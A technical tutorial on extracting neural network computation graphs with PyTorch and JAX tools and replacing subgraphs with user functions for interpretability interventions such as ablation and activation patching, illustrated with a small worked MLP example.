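# Extracting a neural network's computation graph and replacing parts of it with user functions

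## What a computation graph is and how it supports interventions

A neural network is a program that applies a long series of arithmetic operations to its input numbers and returns other numbers. A computation graph represents that program as a directed graph. Each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or an addition, and each edge carries a tensor (an array of numbers) from one operation to another that uses it. PyTorch and JAX, two widely used libraries for writing neural networks, can produce these graphs, mainly so that a compiler can make the model run faster. Researchers who study trained models also use the graphs to find the operations that make up one part of a model, replace them with their own function, and run the edited model to see how the output changes.

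Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the algorithms its parts carry out. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that several earlier projects had followed. Researchers pick a behaviour and a way to measure it, divide the network into a graph of smaller units, and then change units and connections to find out which ones the behaviour depends on. They can draw the graph by hand from what they know of the architecture, or extract it from the model's code so that the nodes are operations the program performs.

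A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. An activation is the value a node produces during a forward pass, so it changes with the input, while the weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. A node's parents are the nodes whose outputs it takes as input. The graphs here contain no cycles, so a computer can evaluate the nodes in any order that puts parents before children.

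### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer adds its results to that vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a language model with 7 billion parameters, write one layer at one position as

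z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the residual stream after layer l, a_l is the output of the attention layer and m_l is the output of the MLP.

Attention moves information between token positions. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to average vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

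Normalisation layers rescale the vector to keep its size under control. McGrath and colleagues' model uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. For the vector (1, 2), the root mean square is √2.5, about 1.58, and the result before the gain is roughly (0.63, 1.26). After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by a final matrix to get the logits, one score for each possible next token.

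Equations like these summarize the program and can omit edges. In the equations McGrath and colleagues print, the MLP in layer l takes the same input as attention, z_(l−1). But they also mention that the MLP comes after attention in their model. Its input then includes a_l, so ablating an attention layer affects the MLP in the same layer. A graph extracted from the code would include that edge from attention to the MLP.

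Researchers divide a model into components, such as attention heads, MLPs and normalisation layers, and study each as a unit. The code is divided into layer objects, called modules in PyTorch, each with its own parameters and forward function. Components often don't match modules. For example, model code commonly computes all the heads of a layer in a single tensor operation inside one module, so no object in the program corresponds to "head 3".

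### A block small enough to work by hand

The following block is an MLP with its residual addition, without normalisation:

y = x + W2·relu(W1·x)

The function relu turns negative entries into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Take x = (1, 2), W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W2 = [[0.5, 0], [1, 1]]. Then W1·x is (3, −1), relu turns this into (3, 0), and multiplying by W2 gives (1.5, 3). Adding x gives the output, (2.5, 5).

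The number of nodes in this graph depends on how finely we divide the computation. A coarse graph has a single node for the MLP, which takes x and outputs (1.5, 3), followed by an addition. A finer graph has five nodes: the input x, the multiplication by W1, the relu, the multiplication by W2 and the addition. Both graphs describe the same function correctly.

A model can be divided into nodes at many levels of detail, and theory does not determine which to use. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that any model fits into a graph with one hidden node whose function is the entire model. At the other extreme, each node is a single neuron, the functions are primitive operations such as dot products, and the graph has something like a billion nodes. Fewer nodes mean more complicated functions. In practice, as Conmy and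 colleagues describe, researchers choose the level at which they want to explain the behaviour. The nodes may be heads and MLPs; separate query, key and value activations within a head (the vectors from which the head computes its attention weights and weighted average); or neurons. Researchers sometimes also use a separate node for each token position.

Even at a fixed level, researchers have some choice about which edges to draw. The program adds each component's output to the residual stream and passes the sum along. Since the stream is a sum, the input of any later component contains the output of every earlier one as a separate term, so many researchers draw direct edges between components many layers apart. The graph that Conmy and colleagues use for GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers, has 32,000 edges. Their algorithm kept 68 of them for the task of completing sentences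 such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Most of the 32,000 edges don't correspond to any line of the model's code, and a graph captured from the code contains a chain of additions in their place.

### Reading the graph as a causal model

*Look Before You Leap* (2023) credits Vig and colleagues (2020) and Geiger and colleagues (2021) with first treating a network's computation graph as a causal graph. McGrath and colleagues give the fullest short argument for doing so, under the heading "the compute graph is the causal graph".

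McGrath and colleagues borrow the concept of a structural causal model from statistics. Such a model has two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables come from outside the model, with some probability distribution over their values. Each endogenous variable has a function that determines its value from the values of its parents. A neural network fits this definition because the prompt is exogenous, the activations and logits are endogenous, and the functions are the operations in the graph. McGrath and colleagues make this claim only about the program, and do not claim that the network has learned a causal model of the world or that it reasons about causes.

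A trained neural network is unusually well suited to causal analysis because a researcher knows every function and parameter in it, can set any variable, and can read all the variables at once. In epidemiology, by contrast, researchers have to guess the causal graph and can seldom set a variable at will. The main difficulty with a network is that researchers don't know what most of its variables mean.

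An intervention, written do(Z = z'), sets the variable Z to the value z' regardless of its parents' values. It replaces the function that computes Z with a constant function that returns z', which removes the edges into Z and leaves every other function unchanged. Everything downstream of Z is then recomputed. In the block, do(relu output = (0, 0)) makes the MLP contribute nothing, so the block outputs its input, (1, 2), unchanged. Researchers call this kind of removal an ablation.

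Zero is only one possible constant. Activation patching overwrites an activation with the value that the same node has on another input. Suppose the other input is x' = (2, 1). Then W1·x' is (3, 1) and the relu output is also (3, 1). Patching that value into the run on (1, 2) gives an MLP output of (1.5, 4) and a final output of (2.5, 6). The two relu outputs differ only in their second entry, so the whole change in y, from 5 to 6 in its second coordinate, comes from that one hidden unit. (Whether to use zero, an average or another input's value is a real methodological choice, since it affects the result.)

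The table shows each of these runs at all five nodes, along with a run that replaces relu with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

| Node | Normal run | Relu output set to zero | Relu output patched from x' | Relu replaced with the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| W1·x | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| relu | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
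| multiplication by W2 | (1.5, 3) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 4) | (1.5, 2) |
| y | (2.5, 5) | (1, 2) | (2.5, 6) | (2.5, 4) |

The graph's edges also determine which effects count as direct. Suppose x is the output of an earlier layer, and a researcher sets it to (0, 0). The block's output falls from (2.5, 5) to (0, 0), a total effect of (−2.5, −5). If the researcher also holds the MLP output at its normal value of (1.5, 3), the block's output falls only to (1.5, 3), so the direct effect, along the edge from x to the addition, is (−1, −2). If the graph represents the whole block as a single node, the researcher can't separate these two effects, because both paths are inside that node. In real models, the total effect of ablating a layer can be misleadingly small because later layers sometimes compensate.

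### Replacing a function with another function

In the last column of the table, the new function still depends on its parent and would return a different value on a different input, so this is not a case of do(Z = z'). Early formal work did not cover such interventions. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an intervention can only assign fixed values to variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call that a hard intervention in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), and define a soft intervention as one that replaces the old function with any other. Sun and Toneva define all interventions this way, with activation patching as a special case, and let the new function take different parents from the old one, as long as those parents come earlier in the graph.

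Geiger and colleagues use a more general kind of intervention, which they call an interventional. It is a rule that takes the old function and returns a new one. For example, the rule "double whatever the MLP produces" changes the block's output to (1, 2) + (3, 6) = (4, 8). They need this generality because researchers often want to change one direction in an activation vector while the original computation determines the rest, and a replacement that discards the old function cannot do this. Software that supports interventions should therefore let a replacement function call the component it replaces.

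Constants are enough for editing a single site. A researcher can run the model once, save the activation, compute the edited value outside the model, and then run the model again with that value patched in. But if a researcher edits every layer and each edit has to account for the ones before it, this method needs a separate forward pass for each layer, as János Kramár explains in a 2024 research update from the Google DeepMind interpretability team. Kramár writes that in this case one wants to patch in "some arbitrary computation".

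### What a hook can reach

The conventional way to do this is with a hook, a callback that the framework runs when the model calls a module. A hook can read or change the module's inputs or outputs. Hooks are convenient and sufficient for many experiments.

These hooks can access only a module's inputs and outputs. In the block, if the MLP is one module, a hook on it receives (1, 2) as input and (1.5, 3) as output. The values between, (3, −1) and (3, 0), are local variables in the module's forward function, and the framework never passes them to the hook. This doesn't matter for ablating the MLP, since overwriting its output with zeros gives (1, 2), exactly as zeroing the relu output does. But to replace relu with the identity, the hook's author would have to fetch W1 and W2 and recompute the whole MLP inside the callback.

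Many MLPs store their two matrices as separate modules, so hooks on those modules expose the values on either side of the non-linear function. Attention is harder to hook because its forward function often computes scores, weights and averages with plain function calls instead of modules. Some libraries work around this by tagging sites in the middle of the computation and running a callback at each one. Kramár regards a callback at every site as sufficient for any intervention, but someone has to write each tag into the model's code, and the code's maintainers may need persuading.

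### Attribution graphs are a different object

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, also uses the phrase "computational graph" in its subtitle, but there it refers to an attribution graph. This kind of graph describes how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. A feature here is a unit in an auxiliary network trained to imitate the model's MLPs, and it often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, the token embeddings (the vectors with which the tokens enter the model), the output logits, and error terms for whatever the auxiliary network fails to reproduce. An edge is a number, the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight that sums up the linear paths from it to the target. To make those paths linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalisation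 denominators fixed at their values on the prompt, so the graph does not explain why a head attended where it did.

The block illustrates the difference between an attribution graph and a computation graph if we treat its two hidden units as learned features. On x = (1, 2), the relu output is (3, 0), so the first unit contributes 3 × 1 = 3 to the second coordinate of y and the second unit contributes 0 × 1 = 0. The remaining 2 comes from x itself, for a total of 5. On x' = (2, 1), the second unit contributes 1. An attribution graph consists of contributions like these, so it has to be redrawn for each prompt. The computation graph has the same five nodes for both inputs, and a computer can execute it.

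The two kinds of graph also differ in exactness. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest auxiliary network for the MLPs of an 18-layer model, without error terms, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Error terms restore the original output on the prompt under study, but the substituted model may still reach it by a different mechanism, so the team tests its graphs with perturbation experiments. A correctly captured computation graph contains the model's own operations, with no learned approximation in between. It is also much harder to interpret, because its nodes aren't labeled with concepts.

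### Capture, match, replace, run

Inserting a user's function into a model through its graph takes four steps. The first, capture, produces the computation graph from the model's code by tracing the code, compiling it or logging a run. For the block, this gives the five nodes in the table. The second, matching, searches that graph for a pattern, which is a small graph usually made by tracing an example function. The pattern "multiply by a matrix, apply relu, multiply by a matrix" has one match in the block, of three nodes. In a transformer whose MLPs have this form, it should have one match in every layer.

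Replacement then redirects the edges. The user's function receives x, which used to go to the first multiplication, and the addition takes the function's output in place of (1.5, 3). The user can also match only the relu node and keep both multiplications, as in the identity experiment. The researcher then runs the edited graph on one prompt or thousands and compares the outputs with those of the original model. Running the graph once before editing it is a useful check, because if it does not return (2.5, 5) for the input (1, 2), the error is in the capture.

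## Capturing the graph of a trained model

Early TensorFlow users had no need to capture a graph, because their Python programs built one and TensorFlow ran it afterwards. *torch.fx* (Reed, DeVito et al., 2021) compares such libraries to small programming languages embedded in Python, and notes that Python's usual debugging tools don't work inside them. PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, executing each operation as soon as Python reaches it. This is more convenient, but no graph of the whole model exists until a tool reconstructs it from the code.

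Most of these tools use tracing, which means they run the model's code once and record the operations. The input can be a real tensor or a stand-in that contains no numbers, and many capture problems depend on which is used.

### Symbolic tracing with torch.fx

PyTorch's torch.fx library passes the model a stand-in called a Proxy. When the model's code adds something to a Proxy, calls a method on it or passes it to a PyTorch function, torch.fx adds a node to the graph and returns a new Proxy for the result. The block from the previous section looks like this in PyTorch:

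```python
class Block(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.w1 = torch.nn.Parameter(torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]]))
        self.w2 = torch.nn.Parameter(torch.tensor([[.5, 0.], [1., 1.]]))

    def forward(self, x):
        pre = self.w1 @ x
        act = torch.relu(pre)
        out = self.w2 @ act
        return x + out
```

Calling `torch.fx.symbolic_trace(Block())` and printing the resulting graph gives:

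```
graph():
    %x : [num_users=2] = placeholder[target=x]
    %w1 : [num_users=1] = get_attr[target=w1]
    %matmul : [num_users=1] = call_function[target=operator.matmul](args = (%w1, %x), kwargs = {})
    %relu : [num_users=1] = call_function[target=torch.relu](args = (%matmul,), kwargs = {})
    %w2 : [num_users=1] = get_attr[target=w2]
    %matmul_1 : [num_users=1] = call_function[target=operator.matmul](args = (%w2, %relu), kwargs = {})
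    %add : [num_users=1] = call_function[target=operator.add](args = (%x, %matmul_1), kwargs = {})
    return add
```

Each line is a node, and the names in its `args` are its incoming edges.

- `%x` is the input. It has two users because both the first multiplication and the final addition take it.
- `%w1` fetches the first weight matrix from the module.
- `%matmul` multiplies that matrix by the input, which gives (3, −1) when x is (1, 2).
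- `%relu` turns this into (3, 0).
- `%w2` fetches the second matrix.
- `%matmul_1` gives (1.5, 3), the output of the MLP.
- `%add` adds the input back, for (2.5, 5).
- The last line is the output node.

This graph has eight nodes instead of five because the weights and the output have their own nodes. The variable names `pre`, `act` and `out` are gone, and torch.fx has named the nodes after their operations.

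An FX graph has six kinds of node. The block uses four of them, and the other two are `call_method`, for a method of a tensor, and `call_module`, for a module that the tracer did not trace into. By default, torch.fx traces through modules that users have written and keeps PyTorch's built-in layers as single nodes. This makes the graph easier to read, but it can hide the parts a researcher wants to examine. For example, PyTorch's attention layer, `nn.MultiheadAttention`, becomes one node that contains all of its heads. Users can override `is_leaf_module` to choose which modules stay as single nodes.

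After tracing, torch.fx generates Python code from the graph and wraps it in a GraphModule, which works like any other PyTorch module. A researcher can therefore edit the graph, run it, step through it with a debugger and trace it again.

Reed and colleagues designed torch.fx for typical models and accepted that it would fail on unusual ones. Their graph of ResNet-50, an image classifier, has 445 operations. PyTorch's older TorchScript tools produced 860 operations when they traced the same model and 2,614 when they translated its source code. Much of the difference comes from control flow that doesn't affect the result. FX turns a loop over twelve layers into twelve copies of the layer's operations, which suits interventions well because every layer has its own nodes to edit.

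Tracing also turns other Python values into constants, which can change the model's behaviour. PyTorch's *torch.fx* reference documentation (2020, last updated May 2026) gives an example with dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training. If the code passes `training=self.training` to the dropout function and the user traces it in training mode, the graph keeps `training=True`. Switching the traced model to evaluation mode then doesn't turn dropout off, and every element of the example's output is wrong. Calling `eval()` before capture avoids this.

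Random numbers cause a similar problem. `torch.rand` draws one value during tracing, and the graph reuses it on every run. In *Use of random and fx symbolic tracing*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user's model applies relu only if a random number is below 0.5. torch.fx traces whichever branch the draw selects and reports no error.

### Bytecode capture with torch.compile

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, captures graphs with a component called TorchDynamo. Python translates source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, before running it. TorchDynamo intercepts a function before its bytecode runs, analyses the instructions and builds an FX graph from them. It can handle many Python constructs that torch.fx cannot, because it doesn't rely on a Proxy to record each operation.

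When TorchDynamo reaches code it can't trace, it ends the current graph, runs that code in ordinary Python, and starts another graph after it. This is called a graph break. The program still gives the right answer, so a few breaks are tolerable for someone who only wants speed. They are a bigger problem for someone who wants to edit the model, because they split the graph into fragments with Python code between them. No edge connects one fragment to the next, and a search can't find a component that a break has cut in two.

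Setting `fullgraph=True` turns every graph break into an error. *Working with fullgraph=False* (PyTorch, 2025) recommends running with `TORCH_LOGS="graph_breaks"` to list the breaks, and with the "eager" backend to make debugging faster. A backend is the part of the compiler that receives the captured graphs. The simplest way to get the graphs is to supply an ordinary Python function as the backend.

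### Whole-program capture with torch.export

torch.export takes a module and example inputs and either returns a single graph of the whole model or fails. The nodes are ATen operators, the basic operations of PyTorch. According to PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025), each node also comes with the shape and number type of its result and a record of the source line that produced it.

For the block, torch.export records the same two multiplications, relu and addition, under names such as `torch.ops.aten.relu.default`. The weights become inputs to the graph alongside x, so there are no `get_attr` nodes. In a larger model, torch.export also flattens all the submodules into one list of operations. `unflatten` can rebuild the module hierarchy, but a user who wants to swap out a module has to name it during capture so that torch.export records how the model calls it.

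Users can choose how finely torch.export divides the computation. The default graph may contain any of about 3,000 operators, including some that overwrite their inputs. Removing the overwriting operators leaves about 2,000. Another option rewrites the graph using only a core set of about 180. This is convenient for a tool that needs a rule for every operator, but the graphs are longer and look less like the original code.

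By default, torch.export traces a model by running its code in the normal Python interpreter with fake tensors, which have a shape and a type but no data. Setting `strict=True` uses TorchDynamo instead, which checks more of the assumptions in the Python code but rejects more programs. PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024) still describes strict tracing as the default, while advising against it, but the signature in PyTorch's *torch.export API Reference* (2025), updated in April 2026, has `strict=False`.

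Both modes treat tensor data as variable and ordinary Python numbers as fixed. If a function computes `x + (y + 7)` and the user exports it with y = 3, the graph contains `x + 10`. The exported program still lists y as an input, but the addition no longer uses it, and passing any value other than 3 causes an error. PyTorch describes the exported graph as sound, meaning it is correct for any input that satisfies the recorded conditions. But the default mode does not check every assumption in the Python code, so comparing the exported model with the original on a few inputs is still worthwhile.

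### Logging a real run

TorchLens, a library for inspecting PyTorch models, records the operations and activations of a forward pass on real data. It can handle branches that depend on the data because the forward pass computes the actual values. But the record covers only the branches executed for that input, so another input may produce a different graph.

A researcher also may not be able to edit and run a log. The PyPI page for *graphpatch 0.2.3*, a competing library, lists activation patching as something TorchLens could not do, in a comparison that seems to date from late 2024. PyTorch's older `torch.jit.trace` turns a recorded run into a runnable program, but Reed and colleagues note that the result may be valid only for tensors of the same shape as the example input.

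### Tracing to a jaxpr

JAX has always relied on tracing. Its transformations, such as differentiation and compilation, work on a jaxpr, which JAX's *Key concepts* defines as a simple functional program made of primitive operations. JAX produces a jaxpr by calling the user's function with abstract values. An abstract value such as `ShapedArray(float32[2,2])` has a type and a shape but no data, and the function can only apply JAX primitives to it or inspect its attributes, such as shape (Necula, 2019, *How JAX primitives work*).

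Here is the block as a JAX function:

```python
def block(x, w1, w2):
    return x + w2 @ jnp.maximum(w1 @ x, 0.0)

print(jax.make_jaxpr(block)(x, w1, w2))
```

It produces this jaxpr, where the dots stand for settings that specify which axes to multiply:

```
{ lambda ; a:f32[2] b:f32[2,2] c:f32[2,2]. let
    d:f32[2] = dot_general[...] b a
    e:f32[2] = max d 0.0:f32[]
    f:f32[2] = dot_general[...] c e
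    g:f32[2] = add a f
  in (g,) }
```

The first line declares the inputs a, b and c, which are x, W1 and W2. `f32[2]` means a vector of two 32-bit numbers. Line d multiplies W1 by x, and line e applies relu by taking the larger of each entry and zero. Line f multiplies by W2, line g adds x, and the last line returns g. Lines d to g give the same four values as the corresponding nodes of the FX graph.

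The jaxpr gives the shape of every value, which the FX graph doesn't, but it has no modules or meaningful names, so it doesn't show that b belongs to an MLP. The weights are inputs because the function takes them as arguments. If the function read them from surrounding variables, JAX would treat them as constants. According to its documentation, JAX lists constant arrays separately at the top level of the jaxpr.

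Some primitives contain nested jaxprs. If the function called `jax.nn.relu` instead of `jnp.maximum`, the maximum would be inside a nested jaxpr, because JAX gives relu its own derivative rule. A conditional has a nested jaxpr for each branch, and a loop over layers can reuse a single one for all layers. Any tool that searches a jaxpr also has to search the jaxprs nested inside it.

### Code that breaks a capture

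Suppose we change the block so that it skips the MLP for some inputs:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    if x.sum() > 0:
        return x + self.w2 @ torch.relu(self.w1 @ x)
    return x
```

Python must check whether the sum is positive, but a Proxy has no value to check, so torch.fx stops with an error that points to the `if`. JAX and torch.export do the same, while torch.compile breaks the graph. *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways* (2025) shows that, for a small function with this kind of branch, torch.compile produces two graphs and one break, or an error under `fullgraph=True`. TorchLens would log the MLP for x = (1, 2) and only the test for x = (−1, −2).

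The usual remedy is to write the branch as an operation, such as `torch.cond` or JAX's `jax.lax.cond`, that takes the condition and two functions. The tracer then captures both functions. An ordinary transformer seldom needs this. Reed and colleagues observe that transformers are flat sequences of tensor operations apart from the loop that generates tokens one at a time. A researcher can leave that loop in Python and capture a single forward pass. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs, are harder to capture because their code often checks which experts received any tokens.

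**Side effects.** Tracing records operations on tensors, and misses other things that the code does:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    act = torch.relu(self.w1 @ x)
    print(act)
    return x + self.w2 @ act
```

With torch.fx, a `print` call in the model runs once, during tracing, and shows a Proxy; the generated code doesn't contain the call. JAX behaves the same way, except that the line runs again whenever JAX retraces the function. This often surprises researchers whose models contain their own logging code. An operation such as saving a tensor to a file makes torch.compile break the graph. The remedies in PyTorch's *Use fullgraph=True to Identify and Eliminate Graph Breaks* include moving the call out of the compiled function and skipping it during compilation.

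Overwriting a tensor is a side effect that can make the graph's edges wrong. Suppose the code computes `a`, calls `a.add_(c)`, which adds `c` to it in place, and then computes `torch.relu(a)`. torch.fx draws an edge from `a` to relu and leaves the `add_` node without any users, even though relu's input depends on the addition. Reed and colleagues treat such operations as undefined behaviour and do not analyse them, because the analysis would complicate every tool that edits the graph. torch.export can rewrite in-place operations as ordinary ones, so that the graph shows the dependency.

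**Changing shapes.** This function divides a tensor by the square root of its number of rows:

```python
def scale(x):
    return x / math.sqrt(len(x))
```

torch.fx refuses to trace it, because `len` must return an actual integer. A user can register `len` and `sqrt` with `torch.fx.wrap`, and the graph will then include both calls. torch.export can trace the function, but if the example has three rows, it treats that number as fixed and rejects inputs with any other number. JAX also stores √3 as a constant, though a function compiled with JAX traces itself again when a new shape arrives.

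For a language model, the shape that changes is usually the length of the prompt. A model exported with a 12-token example will not accept 15 tokens unless the user declares that dimension as variable:

```python
tokens = torch.export.Dim("tokens")
ep = torch.export.export(model, (ids,), dynamic_shapes=({1: tokens},))
```

If the model's code requires a particular length, or one within a certain range, the export fails and the error message suggests a corrected declaration.

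**Operations the tracer can't enter.** A model may call a function written in C++ or a hand-written GPU routine. PyTorch's guide to graph breaks has an example that squares a tensor in C++:

```python
def square(x):
    return square_module.square_cpu(x)
```

TorchDynamo can't trace compiled C++, so it breaks the graph where the model calls a C++ function. The user can register the function as a custom operator and add a fake version that returns an empty tensor of the right shape. The capture then succeeds, with one node for the whole function. A fused attention kernel also appears as one node. It computes the scores, the weights and the average in a single routine, so the attention weights are not on any edge. To expose them, the researcher has to switch the model to an attention implementation written in separate operations before capturing it.

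### graphpatch: compiling module by module

graphpatch is a PyTorch library for activation patching that puts these methods to use on existing models. The user passes it a model and an example input:

```python
pg = PatchableGraph(model, **inputs, use_cache=False)
```

graphpatch then runs torch.compile on each submodule separately and arranges the resulting FX graphs in the same hierarchy as the original modules. A construct that can't be compiled therefore affects only the module that contains it. According to graphpatch's *Notes on compilation*, the library wraps a module with such a construct in an `OpaqueGraphModule`. Users can still patch the module's inputs, outputs, parameters and buffers (stored tensors that training does not adjust), which is about what a hook would allow.

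By default the fallback happens silently, since the library's author considered torch.compile "still new and somewhat rough to use in practice". The risk is limited because graphpatch raises an error at once if a user tries to patch a node that doesn't exist. Users who want to learn of a compilation failure earlier can set `error_on_compilation_failure`, which also gives access to the compiler's original message.

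A user can also write the graph for a difficult module by hand. If the block failed to compile, this function would describe it:

```python
def extract_block(module):
    g = torch.fx.Graph()
    x = g.placeholder("x")
    pre = g.call_function(torch.matmul, (g.get_attr("w1"), x))
    act = g.call_function(torch.relu, (pre,))
    act.name = "hidden"
    out = g.call_function(torch.matmul, (g.get_attr("w2"), act))
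    g.output((g.call_function(torch.add, (x, out)),))
    return g
```

The user supplies this function through the `custom_extraction_functions` option, which maps module types to extraction functions. The placeholder must have the same name as the argument of `forward`, and the output must be a one-element tuple. graphpatch keeps the names the user chooses, so the relu output would be available as "hidden".

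The library uses the same mechanism for models that store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. For layers stored this way, its extraction function multiplies the integers by a scale and divides by 127, which gives researchers a node with ordinary weights to patch.

Every node has an address that starts at the root of the model. For example, graphpatch's guide uses the address "model.layers_8.mlp.down_proj.output" in Llama for the output of the last matrix multiplication in the ninth layer's MLP (layers are counted from zero). The example comes from a demonstration that reproduces ROME, a method that changes a fact a model has learned by editing one MLP weight matrix.

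Another demonstration prevents Llama from writing "Paris" by setting the logit for that token to zero at every position:

```python
with pg.patch({"lm_head.output": ZeroPatch(slice=(slice(None), slice(None), 3681))}):
    ...
```

After the patch, Llama continued "The Eiffel Tower, located in" with "the heart of the French capital". A hook could do the same, since `lm_head` is a module and the patch only changes its output. The address "transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3", from the package page, is a better argument for the graph because it refers to one multiplication inside the activation function of the 18th layer's MLP, and no hook can reach that value.

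Node names like `mul_3` mean little by themselves, but graphpatch can show the source line behind any node and the shape of its value on the example input. If the model calls the same module twice, each call gets its own node, so users can patch one without the other. A hook on that module would run on both calls and would have to count them to tell them apart.

The main obstacle to using graphpatch now is its age, and it no longer appears to be actively maintained. In February 2026, its PyPI page still described version 0.2.3, and the list of packages used to test it includes transformers 4.45.2, an October 2024 release of Hugging Face's model library. The package supports Python 3.8 to 3.12, but Python 3.11 requires PyTorch 2.1 or later and Python 3.12 requires PyTorch 2.4. The page also states that no version of PyTorch can compile on Python 3.13, which stopped being true in early 2025.

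It also can't compile models that use a key-value cache, which stores attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them, so the examples set `use_cache=False`. Without the cache, each new token requires a forward pass over the entire text so far, which is tolerable for short experiments but slow for long outputs. A researcher with a recent model will probably need to fix some of the code, or may prefer to borrow the design.

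### How many operations a tool has to understand

A tool that calculates a property of the whole graph needs a rule for each kind of operation in it, whereas a tool that only edits one component can copy every other node unchanged. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a whole-graph tool built at Google DeepMind and gives an idea of how many rules such a tool needs.

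Opaque serial depth is a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a language model can do without writing anything down. It is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between points that people can interpret, such as the tokens the model reads and writes. A calculator for this measure takes a jaxpr, looks up the depth of each primitive, and finds the longest path through the graph, including any nested jaxprs.

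A multiplication, an addition or a relu adds one step to the depth. A sum of n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a computer can add the numbers in pairs. In the small block, multiplying by W1 takes two steps, one for the products and one for the sums. The relu takes one, multiplying by W2 takes two and adding x takes one, so the block has a depth of 6.

Rules for about 75 kinds of primitive were enough to cover the full architecture of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. Most of the rules are trivial. Reshaping and indexing have depth 0, and operations on single entries generally have depth 1. Seven kinds combine many inputs, as a sum does, and 11 need special treatment, mostly because they contain other jaxprs. One person can write all these rules, though models with other primitives need more. The calculator runs in a few seconds, while the same calculation can take several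 hours by hand. It needs only the architecture, not trained weights, because tracing uses no data.

The calculator somewhat overestimates depth. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it gives 14,856, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues found 11,662 by hand. Across the four models they compared, the calculator's results were 27 to 29% too high. A common reason is that the code multiplies by a matrix and then adds a bias (a learned constant) as a separate operation. Someone working by hand can include the bias in the sum that the multiplication already performs, which often saves a step. The calculator follows the jaxpr, which follows the code. Two programmers can write the same layer in ways that always give the same output but produce different graphs, which makes it harder for any tool to find a component by its operations.

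## Matching a sub-graph by its pattern of operations

The captured graph of a large transformer can have thousands of nodes with names like `matmul_57`, and a researcher who wants to edit its MLPs has to find them first. With pattern matching, they can trace an ordinary function that does what an MLP does, then search the graph for the resulting pattern.

For the MLP in our block, the example function is short:

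```python
def mlp(x, w1, w2):
    return w2 @ torch.relu(w1 @ x)
```

In torch.fx, `replace_pattern` takes the model's graph, a pattern like this one and a replacement. This code repeats the experiment of replacing relu with the identity:

```python
from torch.fx import symbolic_trace, subgraph_rewriter

def mlp_without_relu(x, w1, w2):
    return w2 @ (w1 @ x)

gm = symbolic_trace(Block())
matches = subgraph_rewriter.replace_pattern(gm, mlp, mlp_without_relu)

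print(len(matches))                # 1
print(gm(torch.tensor([1., 2.])))  # (2.5, 4)
```

According to PyTorch's *torch.fx.subgraph_rewriter.replace_pattern*, the search depends only on which operation uses which result, so the variable names in the pattern can differ from those in the model. The pattern also doesn't have to extend to the end of the model, and here the residual addition comes after it. The pattern must use all of its arguments, and the replacement must take the same arguments even if it ignores some of them.

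### How the search works

The comments in PyTorch's *matcher_utils.py*, the source file of the matcher behind `replace_pattern`, describe a backtracking search:

1. The matcher finds the pattern's anchors, which are the nodes whose results go only to the pattern's output. In `mlp`, the only anchor is the second multiplication.
2. It lists the candidates for each anchor, meaning every node in the model's graph that runs the same operation. The block has two, `%matmul` and `%matmul_1`.
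3. It pairs the anchor with a candidate and walks backwards through the inputs of both, comparing the nodes in pairs.
4. When it reaches a placeholder in the pattern, it accepts whatever node is in that position and records the pair. This is called binding the placeholder.
5. If two nodes differ, it gives up on the candidate, erases the bindings made since it started on that candidate, and tries the next one.
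6. It collects the complete matches and drops those that would be unsafe to replace. If two matches overlap, it keeps the earlier one.

The candidate `%matmul` is the block's first multiplication. The anchor's inputs are w2 and relu, and the candidate's inputs are `%w1` and `%x`. The placeholder w2 binds to `%w1`, which is wrong but allowed. The matcher then compares relu with `%x`, the model's input, and the candidate fails.

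The inputs of `%matmul_1` are `%w2` and `%relu`. This time w2 binds to `%w2`, the two relu nodes match, and so do the multiplications before them. The last two placeholders bind to `%w1` and `%x`, which completes the match.

The matcher walks backwards because a tensor has only one producer, so each step leads to a single node. A tensor can have many consumers, so a forward search would have to choose between them. If a pattern has one anchor, the number of comparisons is at most the number of candidates times the size of the pattern. If it has several, the matcher may have to try combinations of candidates. According to the comments, this takes exponential time in theory but is unlikely to be a problem in practice.

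A placeholder that appears twice must bind to the same node both times. For example, the pattern `x + w2 @ torch.relu(w1 @ x)` matches an MLP with its residual addition only if the value added is also the MLP's input. In PyTorch 2.6, two different placeholders also can't bind to the same node, so an attention pattern with separate arguments for the query, key and value inputs will miss self-attention, where all three are the same tensor.

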